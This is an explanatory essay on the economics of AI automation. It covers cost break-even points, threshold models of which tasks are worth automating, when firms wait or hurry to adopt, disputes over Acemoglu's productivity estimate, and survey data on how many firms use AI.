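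As with the complaint summaries, the return depends on whether the result is worth more than it costs, not on what a person would have charged for it. Suppose an engineer pays $20 in tokens for a small dashboard that nobody would have built by hand. Someone who counts only payroll savings will see $20 of extra spending and no saving. But the company gains $30 if the dashboard is worth $50 to it, and loses $15 if the dashboard is worth $5. Even in the second case, the engineer would move up a leaderboard that counts tokens.

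## How quickly do falling costs bring more tasks within reach?

An AI project that loses money this year may make money in a few years, because most of its costs are falling. A firm can use the break-even rule to estimate when that will happen.

Suppose automating a task costs eight times as much as paying a person to do it. Half of that cost is computing and half is integration, the work of connecting the AI to the firm's records and routines. If both halve every year, automation will cost four times as much as the person after one year, twice as much after two, and the same after three.

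Integration probably won't get cheaper that quickly, because most of it is skilled people's time. If its cost falls by only 10% a year while computing still halves, the break-even point is the value of t that solves

**4 × 0.5ᵗ + 4 × 0.9ᵗ = 1**

which is about 13 years. By then computing costs less than a thousandth of what the person costs. Making it free from the first day would bring the date forward by less than two days, while a single halving of the integration cost at the start would bring it forward by more than six years.

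Checking the AI's work gets cheaper only if the reviewer gets faster, because the firm pays for it at the reviewer's wage. The last column assumes that checking costs a fifth as much as having the person do the task.

| Yearly fall in integration cost, while computing halves | Years to break even | Years to break even, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 13.2 | 15.3 |
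| 0% | never | never |

The slowest-falling cost sets the date, so a forecast based only on the price of tokens can be wrong by a decade.

### The forecast for computer vision

Svanberg et al. (2024) estimated that 23% of vision work, measured by pay, was worth automating for firms acting alone. They also projected how that share would grow after 2022 if the cost of a whole system fell at different rates. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) takes ten-year values from the same curves, and the table combines figures from both papers.

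| Yearly fall in the cost of a system | Years for a tenfold fall | Vision work worth automating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | under half in 2042 |
| 22% | 9 | about 50% after ten years |
| 50% | 3.3 | half in 2026, about 80% after ten years |

Each tenfold cut in cost adds roughly 20 percentage points. Even if costs fell at the fastest rate, some vision tasks would still be cheaper for people to do in 2042.

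Svanberg and colleagues also projected what would happen if suppliers sold each system to more firms. If the number of workers a system covers grows by 20% a year, it takes about 13 years to grow tenfold, and much of the work becomes worth automating within a decade. At 5% a year, tenfold growth takes 47 years. They doubted that firms would outsource so many small tasks, and expected most of the spread to come from cheaper systems.

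"Beyond AI Exposure" concludes that job losses would be gradual. If costs halved every year and firms automated each task as soon as doing so saved money, the losses would peak at 6% to 8% of vision work a year. By comparison, about 11% of US private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019 for all reasons. This comparison is a little too reassuring, because the economy created more jobs than it lost in those years, and many of the new ones were the same kind of work at a different employer. If machines took over a task everywhere, workers could not find the same work at another employer.

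It is hard to tell which of these curves matches what has happened. In the fastest one, half of vision work comes within reach by 2026. Li and colleagues repeated the exercise that year and found 10.8%, but the two figures are not comparable. The newer study also reused the older one's engineering costs, so it cannot show whether engineering has become cheaper.

The price of computing for a fixed level of ability has fallen very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, much faster than any of the three rates. If computing were the only cost, the forecast of half by 2026 would have been far too cautious. But engineering was the larger cost for most firms, and nobody has measured how fast it has fallen. Some firms can now avoid most of the engineering cost by giving a photograph to a general model. The curves do not cover this option because they assume a separately trained system for each task.

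Li and colleagues estimate that even if one system per task served the whole country, computer vision would take over work worth less than 4% of US pay.

### A threshold that can move back

These projections all go in one direction, but the set of tasks worth automating can also shrink. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, model this with a threshold. A person takes one hour to do a task, and the alternative is an AI that uses some computing power and some of a reviewer's time. The firm chooses the cheaper method, so it gives a task to AI if the computing required is no more than

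**k\* = γ × (1 − v) × w / p**

where

- k\* is the threshold, the most computing a task can need, including retries, and still be worth automating;
- γ is the efficiency of the AI, so that doubling it halves the computing each task uses;
- v is the hours of review and correction for each acceptable result;
- w is the hourly wage;
- p is the price of computing.

Suppose each task takes a person an hour, the wage is $24 an hour, reviewing the AI's work takes 12 minutes and a chip-hour costs $2. Tasks that need up to 9.6 chip-hours go to the AI, and people keep the rest.

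| Change | Threshold in chip-hours |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| AI becomes twice as efficient | 19.2 |
| Review falls from 12 minutes to 6 | 10.8 |
| Chip rents rise by 22%, as the H100's did in late summer 2026 | 7.9 |
| Chip rents double | 4.8 |
| The wage is $12 | 4.8 |

Faster review makes little difference here because the review was already quick. If review took 48 minutes of the hour, the threshold would be only 2.4 chip-hours, and halving the review time would triple it.

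Automation also affects wages and chip prices. In Esposito and Zhang's model, firms use AI for more tasks when it becomes more efficient, which raises demand for chips. Suppliers provide more computing only at a higher price, and this cancels part of the gain. Displaced workers also push wages down. In the model's simulation of a sudden 50% improvement in efficiency, real wages initially fall by about 9%. In the example, that would lower the threshold from 9.6 to 8.7 chip-hours before counting the gain in efficiency.

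The formula leaves out integration because it describes firms that already have the connections they need. Esposito and Zhang note that for other firms, future savings must also cover the cost of making those connections. This makes the threshold less likely to move back in practice than the formula suggests. If a firm has connected an AI to its records and let its clerks go, it is unlikely to switch back when the AI's cost rises to $25 an hour and a clerk costs $24, because it would have to recruit and train new clerks. A rise in chip prices mostly discourages firms that have not yet automated.

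### Why a firm might wait

A firm may be right to delay automation that would already pay for itself. Suppose a system costs $50,000, lasts five years and saves $20,000 a year. It is a good investment, since it saves twice its price. But if the same system will cost $25,000 next year, waiting cuts the price by $25,000 and gives up only $20,000 in savings. A year later, if the price is about to fall by another $12,500, the firm should buy, because that drop is less than a year's savings.

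Ignoring interest, the firm should wait to automate as long as it expects the price to fall over the next year by more than automation would save in that year. If the $50,000 price is mostly engineering and falls by 10% a year, waiting a year lowers it by $5,000 but gives up $20,000 in savings.

Whether to wait for lower prices matters most with robots. At a wage of $30.50 an hour, a $200,000 Digit saves a warehouse with two shifts about $86,000 a year after its service charge. If the warehouse expects the price to halve within a year, it does better to wait, because it would save $100,000 on the purchase. A warehouse that could keep the robot working 120 hours a week would give up about $153,000 in savings by waiting, so it does better to buy now. A firm doesn't need to wait for cheaper tokens, because it buys them as it uses them and will pay next year's price next year.

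Companies also have reason to delay automation while their existing equipment still works. Suppose a company's phone system costs $10,000 a year to run. An AI system would cost $8,000 a year to run and $30,000 to install, for a total of $14,000 a year if it lasts five years. A company starting from nothing might well choose the AI, because the old kind of system also has a purchase price. A company that already owns the old system saves money by keeping it until it wears out.

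The delay is longer when the whole workplace has to change. Aghion and Bunel describe early electric factories that kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a single turning shaft. The large gains came in the 1910s, about thirty years after the technology appeared, when each machine got its own small motor and engineers could arrange the floor as they liked. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's effect on productivity should appear within a few years. That forecast depends on the starting date, though. Esposito and Zhang date the breakthrough to 2012, when a program called AlexNet transformed image recognition. The same delay from that date would put the gains in about 2042.

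Managers may also fear the first part of the J-curve, when results get worse. The economist Christina McElheran told a conference in January that firms that get through this period then improve their revenue, employment and productivity, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Boost U.S. Productivity by 0.9% Annually Over Next Decade* (2026). A manager who expects to change jobs in two years would face the worse results and leave the gains to a successor. Svanberg and colleagues add that companies resist change in general and workers sometimes resist the automation of their own tasks.

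### What makes firms hurry

Competition can reverse the decision to wait. In the $50,000 example, the firm gained $5,000 by waiting a year. But suppose a rival automates first, can answer customers at night, and takes $8,000 of the firm's profit that year. Waiting then costs $28,000 and gains $25,000, so the firm should buy at once.

A shortage of workers has a similar effect, because without the machine the work would not get done. If the firm cannot fill a job that would cost $20,000 a year and produce $30,000 of value, the machine is worth $30,000 a year to it. That is also more than the $25,000 it would gain by waiting. The California tomato growers who lost their Mexican workers were in this position.

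General models can also make many tasks worth automating at once. Suppose a small firm must spend $30,000 to connect an AI to its records, and each of ten clerical tasks would save $5,000 over the life of the system. No single task would justify the cost, but together the ten would save $50,000. If each task needed a separate system, as in the vision studies, the firm would automate none of them.

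In the threshold model, many tasks can become worth automating at once if they need similar amounts of computing. If a thousand kinds of office task need between 10 and 12 chip-hours each, raising the threshold from 9.6 to 12 makes all of them worth automating. The smooth curves in the vision forecast depend on savings that vary enormously between tasks, so they may be a poor guide to office work that one model can do.

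### From a cost estimate to a growth forecast

The 23% estimate became influential because the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) used it to predict how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. The measure is total factor productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The prediction uses a standard result called Hulten's theorem, by which the gain is the share of the economy that the technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. Aghion and Bunel set out the calculation as four factors:

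**0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%**

where

- 0.199 is the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI;
- 0.23 is the share of those tasks worth automating;
- 0.27 is the average saving in labour costs on each one;
- 0.57 is labour's share of the cost of such tasks.

A gain of 0.7% over ten years is about 0.07 percentage points a year. In a $30 trillion economy, the full gain would be worth about $210 billion a year by the end of the decade, which is a lot of money but a small effect for a technology that people compare with electricity.

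The second factor is for firms that each build their own vision system. Replacing it with Svanberg and colleagues' figure of 88%, for systems shared across the whole country, raises the gain from 0.7% to 2.7% with no change to what AI can do.

Aghion and Bunel object to the 23% for two reasons. Keeping it constant for ten years means assuming that AI systems will not get any cheaper. The figure also describes computer vision, while the share of exposed tasks it is multiplied by comes from a study of language models. They used 50% for this second factor and also changed the first and third.

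| Change to the calculation | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Share worth automating rises from 23% to 50% | 1.5% | 0.15 points |
| Share exposed also rises from 19.9% to 60% | 4.6% | 0.46 points |
| Labour saving also rises from 27% to 40% | 6.8% | 0.68 points |

The dispute about cost accounts for slightly more than a doubling of the result, and the wider definition of exposure triples it. The wider definition is also the hardest change to defend, because the 60% comes from a study that rates the abilities each job needs, and a job can need abilities that AI has without AI saving 40% of its labour. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also starts from Acemoglu's framework but uses another definition, which counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate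 at least half of its activities.

Aghion and Bunel took their 50% from the curve for costs falling 22% a year because the price of computing was falling at about that rate, but the curve describes the cost of a whole system, including engineering. If engineering gets cheaper more slowly than chips, 50% is too high for firms that build their own systems. If firms can rely on general models instead, it may be too low.

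*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the calculation's narrow scope as well as its inputs. The formula covers only cheaper production of existing goods and services. Aghion and Bunel's estimate has the same limit, and they say that AI might also speed up the discovery of new ideas, which could raise the growth rate permanently.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) leaves the cost factor out of its estimate. It multiplies 19.9% exposure by a productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57% to get about 20% over ten years. It assumes that automation will stay profitable because computing costs almost nothing compared with a professional's pay. That is true of computing, but the assumption leaves out the costs of integration and review. Restoring the 23% cost factor would cut the result to 4.6%.

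The 175.1% also overstates the possible saving in labour costs. A worker who gets 175% more done needs 64% less time for each piece of work, so the saving cannot be more than 64%. Using 64% instead lowers the estimate from about 20% to about 7%, close to Aghion and Bunel's. Restoring the 23% as well lowers it to about 1.7%.

Most other estimates are between the extremes. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper, puts AI's contribution to total factor productivity at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, and to labour productivity at 0.4 to 0.9 points. The second range is higher because workers also produce more when firms invest in more equipment for them. The economist Jonathan Haskel bases his estimate on firms' investment in software, data and similar assets instead of on tasks. According to MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, a summary of a talk, his central estimate is that AI will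 add as much as 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

### When automation pays for more automation

In Acemoglu's formula, the forecaster chooses in advance what share of work AI takes over. In *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy from Epoch AI, the share depends on how much people invest. Investors pay for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The economy then produces more, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

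In a simple model, the share of tasks AI can do starts above zero, because machines already do some work, and rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute until it reaches 100%. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks today and would need a million times more effective compute to do them all. Each tenfold increase then adds 15 percentage points. If effective compute triples every year, full automation takes almost 13 years. If profits from automation speed up that growth, so that effective compute triples in the first year, quadruples in the second, grows fivefold in the third and so on, full automation takes less than eight years.

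The figure of one million is made up, and nobody knows the right number. The *GATE* paper says that users can replace the function with any other that links computing to automation. Its basic assumption, which other models share, is that training AI with more computing lets it automate more complex tasks.

A function of this kind leaves out the cost of fitting AI to each workplace, so it resembles the earlier example without the integration cost. If that cost falls by 10% a year whatever happens to computing, extra investment in chips does not bring the break-even date closer. But if AI agents can do most of the integration work, by reading a firm's old records and writing the software that connects them, more computing makes integration cheaper too, and the 13 years in the example would fall towards three. Whether agents can do this matters more to the speed of automation than the choice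 between 23% and 50%, and there is little direct evidence on it yet.

### How many firms use AI now?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025, as Esposito and Zhang report. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17% because of the new wording, so the two series cannot be joined. The share reached 24% on the new question in October 2026.

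Firms have become better at predicting their own AI use. According to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, businesses in late 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecasts at the end of 2025 were much closer. Slightly more than a fifth thought they would be using AI six months later, and the actual share in the second quarter of 2026 was a little above 21%. Such steady, predictable growth looks more like firms carrying out their plans than suddenly crossing a threshold.

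Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers are not a random sample of American firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI, though the executives who answered spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week using it themselves. Most American firms are very small, so a survey that counts each firm equally gives a lower figure than one that gives more weight to large employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

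In October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, according to Census Bureau survey figures charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). The chart, which updates one that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, shows use rising in firms of all sizes during 2026. Apollo's chart had seemed to show large companies losing interest.

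Large firms would be more likely than small ones to use AI even without fixed costs, because they have more departments that could adopt it. If each department had an independent 10% chance of using AI, 10% of one-department firms would use it, compared with 41% of five-department firms. So the gap fits the idea that fixed costs hold small firms back but doesn't establish it. The rate among small firms is more informative. Nearly a quarter of firms with 20 to 49 staff already use some kind of AI, although almost no firm in Li and colleagues' model would buy its own vision system. Ready-made products have evidently removed much of the fixed cost, at least for simple uses.

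None of these surveys measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether it has automated its whole accounts department or has one employee who drafts letters with a chatbot. Payrolls are a better test of replacement. Esposito and Zhang found that, up to early 2026, industries whose work is more exposed to language models had not lost significantly more jobs at existing workplaces than other industries.

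Their model suggests why slow adoption would be hard to detect. If AI suddenly became 50% more efficient, paid hours would fall by 4.6% at once, which would show up in the national figures. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, hours would fall by at most 0.23% and recover within about seven years, as firms expanded and new products created work. The payroll data rule out the sudden drop but are consistent with either the small one or no effect.

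Esposito and Zhang expect the effect to appear first in the hiring of young people for exposed jobs. They cite a tracker from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, which showed in August 2026 that employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 20% behind that of their peers in other occupations. For workers of all ages, the gap was 7%. Something other than AI may explain part of the gap, since young Danes in exposed occupations also did worse, but not because of the firms that had adopted chatbots.
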